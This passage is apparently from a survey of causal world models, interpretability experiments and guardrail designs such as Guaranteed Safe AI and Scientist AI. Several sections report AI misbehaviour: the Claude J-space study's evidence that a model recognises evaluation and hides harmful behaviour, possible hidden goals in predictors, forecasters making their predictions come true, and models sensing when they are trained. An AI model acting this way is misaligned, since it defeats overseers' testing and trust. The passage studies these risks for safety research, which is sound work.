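On the seventh benchmark, which asks for numerical estimates, the average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3. On the other benchmarks, training mainly improved calibration, and rescaling alone did better on three of the five tests where the table allows a comparison. Rescaling has to be fitted to each test, while the training was not, and combining the two usually worked best. Bayesian Teaching, in the last row of the table, tests whether a model draws the right conclusion from evidence. Each question has three options, so guessing would score 33%.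 Training raised Llama's score from 37.8% to 39.3%. On new tasks, training seems to have mostly reduced overconfidence and only slightly improved the ability to weigh evidence.

Zhang and colleagues treat the programs' posteriors as ground truth, but they checked only some of the programs. In one printed scenario, the program's answer doesn't fit the story. A pickleball pair wins comfortably on a calm morning, then narrowly loses to a different pair in strong wind, late in a tiring day. The question is how likely the first pair is to win a rematch comfortably on a calm, cool morning, and the program's answer is 0. Under the standing instructions, a lower number favours the first team on questions about which team wins, so 0 could also mean certain victory, but the story doesn't support that either.

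If the program that produced an answer is kept, a reader can find the line that caused a mistake. Once a language model has been trained on thousands of such answers, the mistake becomes a slight change spread across its weights. A coach who thinks 0.7 is too pessimistic for a shoulder injury can then no longer change just that number. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues more generally for keeping beliefs separate. If a household's security system stores the belief that a parcel is due, cancelling the order changes only that belief, and the owner can trace its effect on the decision to raise an alarm.

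One can only test a trained model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues edited one story in eight steps, each making a player called Jamal look stronger. The trained model's estimate of his strength correctly kept rising at the last two steps, while the untrained model's levelled off. This result is reassuring about the trained model's estimates of Jamal's strength, but it doesn't show what the model assumes about anything else.

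### Planning with programs learned from data

A story with three match results provides too little data to test the program written for it well, but a simulator can produce as many records as needed. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to correct what a language model has written. To run a simulated business, the system builds a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions.

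GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, first reads the simulator's documentation. It writes ordinary code for effects that are certain, such as the price of a new ride, and drafts a causal graph for uncertain quantities such as customer numbers. The system then revises the code wherever its predictions are wrong, accepting a change only if it also helps on separate validation data. For the graph, it searches for the highest value of

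average log-likelihood of the data − λ₁ × (edges / variables²) + λ₂ × log P("yes").

The middle term penalises complicated graphs. P("yes") is the probability that the language model outputs "yes" when asked whether the graph agrees with the documentation, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms. Neural networks then estimate each variable from its causes, so only the graph is readable.

In the first test, a planner ran a coffee shop for 50 days, trying out actions in the world model before choosing one. Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared the learned graph with three worse graphs.

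| Graph | Error in predicting money | Error in predicting customers | Money after 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with the language model's help | 128.8 | 32.6 | 9,951 |
| No links between the uncertain variables | 126.1 | 37.0 | 4,853 |
| Learned from a random start, without the language model | 127.3 | 31.3 | 1,670 |
| Variables linked in a random chain | 133.2 | 30.3 | 988 |

The random chain predicted customer numbers slightly better than the learned graph, but the planner earned a tenth as much with it. Business changes little from one day to the next, so a model with the wrong causes can still forecast tomorrow well. It fails when the planner uses it to choose between actions, as the pneumonia models would have failed if hospitals had used them to send patients home. Even the best graph contained a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk, though it also contained a true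 link missing from the documentation, from customer satisfaction to the number of customers that day.

In the second test, the planner had to keep a theme park from going bankrupt. It survived 50 days in 95% of runs with the full system, 47% with a random chain, and 29% with no links. The best version of WALL-E, an earlier system that uses a language model to predict each next state, survived in 27%. WALL-E took about 20 times as long per prediction, so it could explore far fewer plans in the same hour per decision. The version without links was as fast as the full system, so its lower survival rate is better evidence that the graph matters.

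The system had a good deal of help in achieving these results. The researchers told it which variables were random, and its training data for the theme park came from a planner with access to the real simulator. In the coffee-shop tests, the planner also used the simulator for all deterministic effects.

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, gave their system less to go on. It learns the rules of a survival game from a single playthrough, with no goals or rewards, and the player can die. A language model explores, and for every change it observes, it writes a small law with a precondition and an effect. One law might apply whenever a zombie is near the player and give probabilities for the zombie's next move. Where several laws cover the same thing, the system combines them:

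P(outcome) ∝ Π φᵢ(outcome)^θᵢ,

where φᵢ is the probability under law i and θᵢ is a weight that it learns from the playthrough. Suppose a good law gives an 80% chance that the zombie approaches and a bad one gives 10% (invented numbers). With equal weights of 1, the combined chance is 31%. If the bad law's weight falls to 0.1, the chance rises to 76%, and at zero the bad law has no influence. Someone reading the model can therefore see each law and how much it counts.

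To test the laws, Khan and colleagues gave the system 7 to 11 candidates for the game's next state. One was the true state and the rest were impossible, such as a player making a tool without the materials. The system ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for weights learned with the method from PoE-World, an earlier system, and 8.5% for a random model. It beat PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 game scenarios.

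In all three planning tests, it still picked the better of two plans, such as making a pickaxe before trying to mine stone. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The two plans were also very different, and a rough model may be enough to predict that mining without a pickaxe fails. Choosing between two sensible plans would be a harder test.

### Errors that exact inference leaves in place

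An inference algorithm computes the consequences of whatever program it receives, even if the program is wrong. The Kay program probably contains an error. In its English background, the injury weakens Kay in matches after the one where it happened, and the simplified code above follows that. The real code calls a helper function named `any_previous_time_inclusive`. If the helper does what its name suggests, the injury also weakens Kay in match 1.

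In the small example, Kay must then have beaten Avery while pulling at 70% strength, which is possible only if Kay's strength is 100 and Avery's is 60. Kay's chance of winning a rematch rises from one in three to certainty. The injury was supposed to lower Kay's chances, but it now applies equally to both matches and cancels out. With continuous strengths and varying effort, the difference would be smaller, but the inference is exact either way.

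A program about a canoe racer called Quinn has a different problem. A participant had written that Quinn was a newcomer with much less practice than the others. The language model added that inexperienced racers put in less effort and are "probably less strong". Its code then defined an inexperienced racer as someone whose effort and strength are both below a threshold. Conditioning on Quinn's inexperience therefore makes it certain that Quinn is weak, however many races Quinn wins. The code also leaves out technique, the obvious thing that practice improves. A strong newcomer who tries hard may still be slow because of poor technique, but the definition rules out such a person.

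Wong and colleagues found other mistakes by reading the code. Some programs did not average the rowers' speeds, although the English description called for it. Early programs often got the timing of events wrong, until the researchers added an example with suitable functions to the prompt. They give no counts for these errors.

Their system's automatic checks would miss most of this. The language model scores its own background text, and the finished program only has to run and return an answer. Comparing several programs is another possible check, but Wong and colleagues found that theirs were too alike, so agreement is weak evidence. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that their programs agree closely with the earlier ones, but the researchers had reused nearly the same prompts. The posterior predictive checks used on the lockdown model need more data than a story provides, and the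 coffee-shop results show that a model can predict well even when it has the wrong causes. Testing interventions is a stronger check where a simulator or an experiment makes it possible.

The remaining way to catch these errors is for people to read the programs. Zhang and colleagues suggest such audits as future work, but neither they nor Wong and colleagues measured how many errors a reader would catch. The apartment-price experiments give reason for caution, since people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. The fluent comments in machine-written programs may also make errors harder to notice. The comment above Kay's injury correctly refers to previous matches, and a reader who trusts it may not look closely at the helper's name. Researchers could test this by planting errors like Kay's and Quinn's in a set of programs and comparing how many of the errors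 people find with and without the comments.

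## Causal experiments inside neural networks

Unlike the program about Kay, a trained language model has no line of code that a reader could check, but researchers can experiment on the network itself. Its activations are the numbers its neurons compute for a particular input, and anyone with access to the network can overwrite them partway through a calculation and see how the output changes.

Causal experiments inside a neural network avoid the main difficulty in the medical and economic cases, where one of each person's two potential outcomes is always missing. A network can process the same input twice, once normally and once with one activation changed. If nothing in the calculation is random, the difference between the outputs is the effect of that change, with no confounding to adjust for. Working out what the activation represents is harder than measuring this effect.

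### Information that a network has but does not use

A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that illustrates the difference. The network takes a number x, computes the three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs their weighted sum, with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is always x.

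| Activation | Normal value | Weight | Can a probe read x from it? | Does changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | 0 | Yes | No |
| Second | 0 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Third | x | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The first and third activations both carry information about x, so a probe cannot distinguish them. An intervention can, because of the two, only the third affects the output. Intervening on the second activation also changes the output, although that activation normally contains no information about x.

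### Swapping part of a sum

Researchers usually want to know more than whether an activation matters. They want to know whether the network follows a particular method. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a common theory for experiments that test this. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results:

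τ(network after intervention I) = simple model after the matching intervention,

where τ translates the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables. This equation alone does not say where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of neurons and leaves any others unassigned.

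Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first computes a + b and then adds c (an invented example). Ordinary tests cannot confirm this, because every correct method of adding gives the same totals. An interchange intervention can:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and save the activations that we think hold a + b. Here their value should be 9.
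3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.

If we are right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer for either input. Other possibilities lead to different outputs.

| What the swapped activations really hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The whole total | 16 |
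| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. A score of 100% across all possible interventions would mean that the simple model is an abstraction of the network. In a task with only two answers, guessing would score about 50%.

### Distributed alignment search

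A network may spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two hidden neurons,

n₁ = a + b + c and n₂ = a + b − c,

and outputs n₁. The activations are (6, 0) for the base input and (16, 2) for the source. Swapping the first neuron gives 16 and swapping the second gives 6, so neither neuron holds a + b. But a + b is the average of the two, so it lies along the diagonal between their axes. If we move the base activations along that diagonal until n₁ + n₂ matches the source's total of 18, we get (12, 6), and the network outputs 12.

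*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, to find such directions automatically. If r stands for the activations, each swap computes

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

The rows of Q are perpendicular directions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The formula takes the source's values along those directions and keeps the base's values along all others. DAS starts with arbitrary directions, performs swaps on many pairs and adjusts Q by gradient descent so that the network gives the predicted answers a higher probability. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on pairs they did not use in the search.

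The search needs many pairs because a wrong direction can fit a single pair by chance. In the example, a direction about 34 degrees on the other side of the first neuron's axis also gives 12, but it fails on other inputs. Researchers using DAS first had to try different numbers of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that number part of the search and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model.

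The first DAS experiments perfectly matched small networks to variables for two relations: whether two items are equal and whether one word entails another. However, the entailment variable could be broken down into the identities of the two words, so a perfect score did not show whether the network stored the relation itself or the words needed to work it out.

### Predicting a language model's mistakes

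Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether variables found in this way can help predict when a model will be wrong. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- **Names:** complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once.
- **PriceTag:** say whether a price lies between two limits.
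- **RAVEL:** recall facts.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- **UnlearnHP:** follow an instruction.

Earlier research had worked out a simple causal model for each of the first two tasks, but only part of the mechanism for the other three. Huang and colleagues used DAS to find the main variables, then tried two ways of predicting whether an answer would be correct.

Counterfactual simulation takes the activations for a variable from the new question and inserts them into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly. In the names task, for example, the variable records whether the right name came first or second. If Llama computed it properly for the new sentence, inserting it into a familiar sentence should make Llama choose the name in the corresponding position. The method averages the results over the familiar questions:

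P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B),

where Y is the answer, V is the variable and B is everything else in the activations.

Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to recognise the variable's possible values, such as "first" and "second", and uses the classifier's confidence on the new input as the forecast. Confidence should be low if the activations fall between the usual values or outside their normal range.

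The baselines were the probability Llama assigned to its own answer and probes trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without causal tests. On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation beat the best baseline on only two of the five tasks. Huang and colleagues then changed each task's inputs in two ways without changing the task. The table shows AUC for five of the ten changes, using the best version of each baseline.

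| Task and change | Llama's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
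| UnlearnHP, greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and raised average AUC by 13.84% over the earlier baselines. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

In Nastl and Hardt's benchmark, by contrast, restricting models to causal features did not help in new settings. One likely reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues identified causes by experiment, while Nastl and Hardt had to rely on published research and judgment. Another is that a trained network's weights are the same for every input, whereas the effect of schooling on income can vary between states.

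The method requires extra computation, because the model must run again for every familiar question that receives the activations. It also needs a good guess about how the model solves the task. For MMLU, the researchers knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, and the gain was small. High interchange accuracy also does not guarantee good forecasts. Some variables in early layers had strong effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because Llama computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. When two candidate locations have similar interchange accuracy, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that better predicts mistakes.

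### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues built their tiny network to show that a successful swap can be misleading. For inputs of 1 and 5, its activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we run the network on 1, but replace the component of its activations along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from the run on 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if that direction carried the input through the network.

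But the first activation has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0 in normal use. The swap uses how the first activation differs between the inputs to push the second away from 0. The network then produces the expected answer through a route it does not otherwise use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the names task. They used DAS to look for the direction that encodes which position to ignore. They searched separately in an MLP layer, a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the shared vector that every layer reads and adds to. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. Above 100%, the wrong name is on average more likely.

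| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole layer did nothing useful, but swapping one direction in it had a large effect. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later layers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

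In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The first objection has some force, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of their tiny network can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one, with one of the other two directions disconnected and the other dormant.

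The GPT-2 result is harder to explain away in this way because the activations belong to separate components. The MLP layer could contain two signals that normally cancel out, which would explain why swapping the whole layer has no effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require. In any case, swapping the whole component and removing the disconnected part are checks that take little compute, and both sides' arguments support reporting more than the success rate of one swap.

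### Mappings that do the network's work

DAS assumes that a network stores a variable along straight directions. Networks might store some variables in more complicated ways, so one could replace Q with any reversible mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes causal abstraction meaningless. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under the following conditions:

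- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to assign some to each step of the algorithm.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs, as interchange interventions do. The adding network shows why a match is always possible. If its activations identify all three inputs, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute a + b from them. After the swap, the mapping can select activations that make the network output the required total. The network would pass even if it actually adds b and c first, because the mapping does the addition.

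Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such mappings can be learned, using the names task and small Pythia language models. With a flexible mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave near-perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training. With straight directions, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Flexible mappings also obscured where variables were. In a network that compares pairs of items, straight directions worked worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the flexible mapping worked well in all of them.

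The most obvious restriction is to allow only straight directions. That seems reasonable for language models, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large model storing a causal variable in a non-linear way. But small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, sometimes do this, so a researcher who allows only straight directions could miss a real variable.

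Another restriction is that the mapping must work on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which is good evidence that it had memorised details of the names. The theorem does not cover whether a mapping can be learned from limited data or will generalise. Researchers could also report how accuracy rises with the mapping's complexity, as some do for probes, but they have not agreed on how much complexity is too much.

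Tests that use straight directions can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular noun and "are" after a plural one. Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to the rest of the model. A swap along the direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb can make the model write "the man is" but "the woman are". The test then suggests that the model chooses verbs by gender, even though it never uses the added neuron.

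The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, unlike the second activation in the tiny network, so checking for dormant directions would not catch the error. The researchers found such false variables in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing interchange tests is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. The swap should also fail when the proposed explanation is absurd, so a useful control is to search for a rule the model clearly does not follow, such as verbs agreeing with gender.

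### Experiments on Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised a study of its own commercial models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for representations of words that a model could say, even if it never does. Its method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer:

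J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer.

Here h is the residual stream, and the average covers later positions in the text and a thousand prompts. Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" consists of activations made from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, choosing replacements outside the model's ten most likely answers. To test whether these directions had a special role, they also split each concept's overall representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and scaled swaps of the two parts to the same size.

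| What they swapped | Target reached the five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| Part of the representation inside the J-space | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The part of a concept's representation inside the J-space typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance but had most of the effect on the answer. The rest of the representation had a 5% effect, which fell to zero when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space in later layers.

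These directions were chosen for their effect on words, so it is not very surprising that they change which word the model outputs. A test with a delayed effect is more informative. The researchers inserted the direction for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 was processing a question about whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model mentioned lightning at the point in its answer where it reported the thought, rather than immediately. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which is a useful start but not an independent test of the results on Claude.

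The 88% and 59% are success rates in one kind of task, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer. None of these percentages measures how much of Claude's behaviour the J-space explains. With the J-space suppressed, the model can still write fluently and understand its input, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. Much of its ordinary behaviour therefore seems to depend on processes outside the J-space.

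In some tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised that it was being evaluated. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Safety auditors can therefore use such experiments to find problems that ordinary testing would miss. But the basic lens has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, so finding no suspicious words would be weak evidence that the model has no harmful plan.

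## Proposals to make advanced AI safe with explicit world models

Auditors who search a trained network for a harmful plan cannot be sure they have looked in the right place. Some researchers therefore want to build AI systems around an explicit model of the world, and let a system act only if that model predicts the action is safe enough. Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI are two such designs.

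### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles, but only if conditions on the road stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

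Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their design has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

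Suppose the operator of a regional power grid asks an AI system to cut tomorrow's costs (an invented example). The system proposes to switch off one of two backup generators. The specification says that the chance of the hospital losing power must stay below 1 in 100,000 per day. In the world model, the hospital loses power if the main line fails and no backup generator starts. Each generator fails to start one time in 50. Engineers know only that the line's daily chance of failure is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. Economists call a range without probabilities attached Knightian uncertainty, and a cautious verifier uses its worst end:

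two generators: 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1 in 1,250,000

one generator: 1/500 × 1/50 = 1 in 25,000

The verifier rejects the plan, and the AI system has to look for savings elsewhere.

The world model has to be causal because switching off a generator is an intervention. If operators have only done this on calm days, when lines rarely fail, the records will make switching one off look safer than it is. The verifier can work without causal knowledge, but its guarantee is only as good as the model. Multiplying the generators' failure rates assumes that they fail independently. If a heatwave can stop both, so that the second fails in half the cases where the first does, the risk with two generators is 1 in 50,000, which already exceeds the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate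 danger rather than underestimate it.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. If an ordinary AI agent proposed to switch off the generator, Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, using a Predictor trained in advance:

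1. **Separate facts from claims.** If the manufacturer's brochure says that the generator starts 99% of the time, the training data record only that the manufacturer said so. Whether it is true becomes a latent variable. A logged test of the generator goes in as a fact.
2. **Estimate probabilities.** The Predictor, a neural network, approximates the posterior probability of any statement given the data. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes latent statements, such as "heat stops both generators", and the system averages over them.
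3. **Compare acting with not acting.** The guardrail asks how likely a blackout is in each case.
4. **Veto.** It blocks the action if acting raises the log odds of harm by more than a threshold.

Suppose the brochure's claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the manufacturer would print it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false (these numbers are invented). Reading the brochure then raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%. A language model trained to imitate brochures would instead learn to repeat the claim.

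Switching off the generator multiplies the odds of a blackout by 50, so a guardrail that allows at most a tenfold increase would block it. But a guardrail that limits only the increase in log odds would allow an action that raises the chance of harm from 10% to 50%, because that multiplies the odds by only nine. The grid's specification avoids this by limiting the probability itself.

The posterior ranges over structural causal models like the hospital program, each written as code that returns the equation for any variable. The suggested prior favours short programs. Causal modelling also matters because the system's own forecasts can change events. If the system announces a 30% risk of a blackout, people may use less electricity and the risk may fall to 5%. Bengio and colleagues treat the announcement as an intervention and use separate code to search for a forecast that will still be correct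 after people hear it.

A forecaster rewarded whenever its predictions came true might learn to make them come true. Training for Scientist AI must therefore be "consequence-invariant", which means it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Later events can enter the training data for the next version, but only as ordinary records.

### A cautious bound on harm

Any such guardrail has to combine many theories about the world into one estimate of the probability of harm. The posterior average can be far too low if the true theory has low posterior probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) seeks an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever theory that is.

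Suppose the guardrail is considering three theories about a generator after a repair (invented numbers):

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the agent relies on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 90% | 0.1% |
| Slightly faulty | 9% | 5% |
| Badly faulty | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is about 1%. The simplest cautious rule instead picks the theory τ̃ with the largest value of

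P(τ | D) × h(τ),

where D is the data and h(τ) is the chance of harm under theory τ. The three products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.005, so the rule picks "badly faulty" and reports a 50% chance of harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this figure is eventually at least as high as the true one if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the true theory τ\* has the highest posterior. Since τ̃ has the largest product,

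P(τ\* | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ\* | D) h(τ\*).

Dividing by P(τ\* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ\*). The theorem does not tell a user how much data is enough.

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its data are not independent draws. For this case, the researchers rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories that remain. In the example, the result depends heavily on α:

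| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Works normally | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | Works normally, slightly faulty | 5% |
| 0.005 | All three | 50% |

If α < δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This works because data generated by the true theory rarely lower its posterior probability much. The chance that this posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ, so a small enough α keeps the true theory on the list.

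That protection can make the guardrail overcautious. For 95% confidence, α must be below 1 in 20,000 if the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000. If the prior halves with every extra bit of program length, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³². With α that small, many far-fetched, alarming theories could stay on the list, and the guardrail might veto almost everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among six open problems.

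The proofs also assume that the true theory is among the candidates, that the guardrail has the exact posterior, and that someone has defined harm. Suppose the first assumption fails because a coin is fair but the only candidate theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior then swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

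### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simulated game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn points, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The agent learns from noisy rewards. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is close to the average reward expected from the best arm, so good arms are also dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting, with up to 25 turns per game.

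| How the guardrail estimated harm | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory, given to it for comparison | Almost no explosions with a strict threshold, many with a 10% threshold |
| Posterior average | No explosions with a strict threshold, frequent ones with looser thresholds |
| Cautious list, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost everything |
| Cautious list, middling α | Much like the average, sometimes safer and sometimes not |
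| Cautious list, α near 1 | Few rejections and frequent explosions |
| Simplest cautious rule | About as conservative as α near 0 |

Even a guardrail given the true probability of harm was dangerous with a 10% threshold, because an agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of causing at least one. A limit on the risk per action must therefore account for the number of actions.

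The cautious list did not clearly beat the simple average. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem provides no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The game is good evidence of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it provides little evidence about larger problems, because exact inference over 1,024 theories is easy.

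### Could training produce a dangerous predictor?

The Scientist AI Predictor would only approximate the posterior, and its errors might hide danger. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level. Its main theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

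Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were 1 in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which a Predictor is very unlikely to produce by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, describes the resulting risk as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The conclusion depends mostly on those conditions, since the inequality itself is simple algebra. The researchers argue that C and R are small but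 do not measure either.

If goal-directed computation inside a network helps it predict, dangerous networks could be much more common among accurate Predictors than among random ones, and R would not be tiny. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to appear in the Explainer's written reasoning, where auditors could find it, or else cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

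The theorem also measures harm relative to the posterior, so it does not cover mistakes caused by gaps in the data. If the data contain no sign that heat can stop both generators, even a perfect Predictor will underestimate the risk. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or groups of interacting Predictors either.

### What LawZero and Safeguarded AI have built

LawZero began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article, puts the funding at $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. LawZero has also announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

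LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is mainly theory and design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but does not provide an algorithm for it. LawZero has also published experiments, but they tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. When researchers masked or added noise to the models' activations for a sentence, the models could tell which sentence had been targeted. The researchers suggest that a model might use such signals to recognise that it is being trained.

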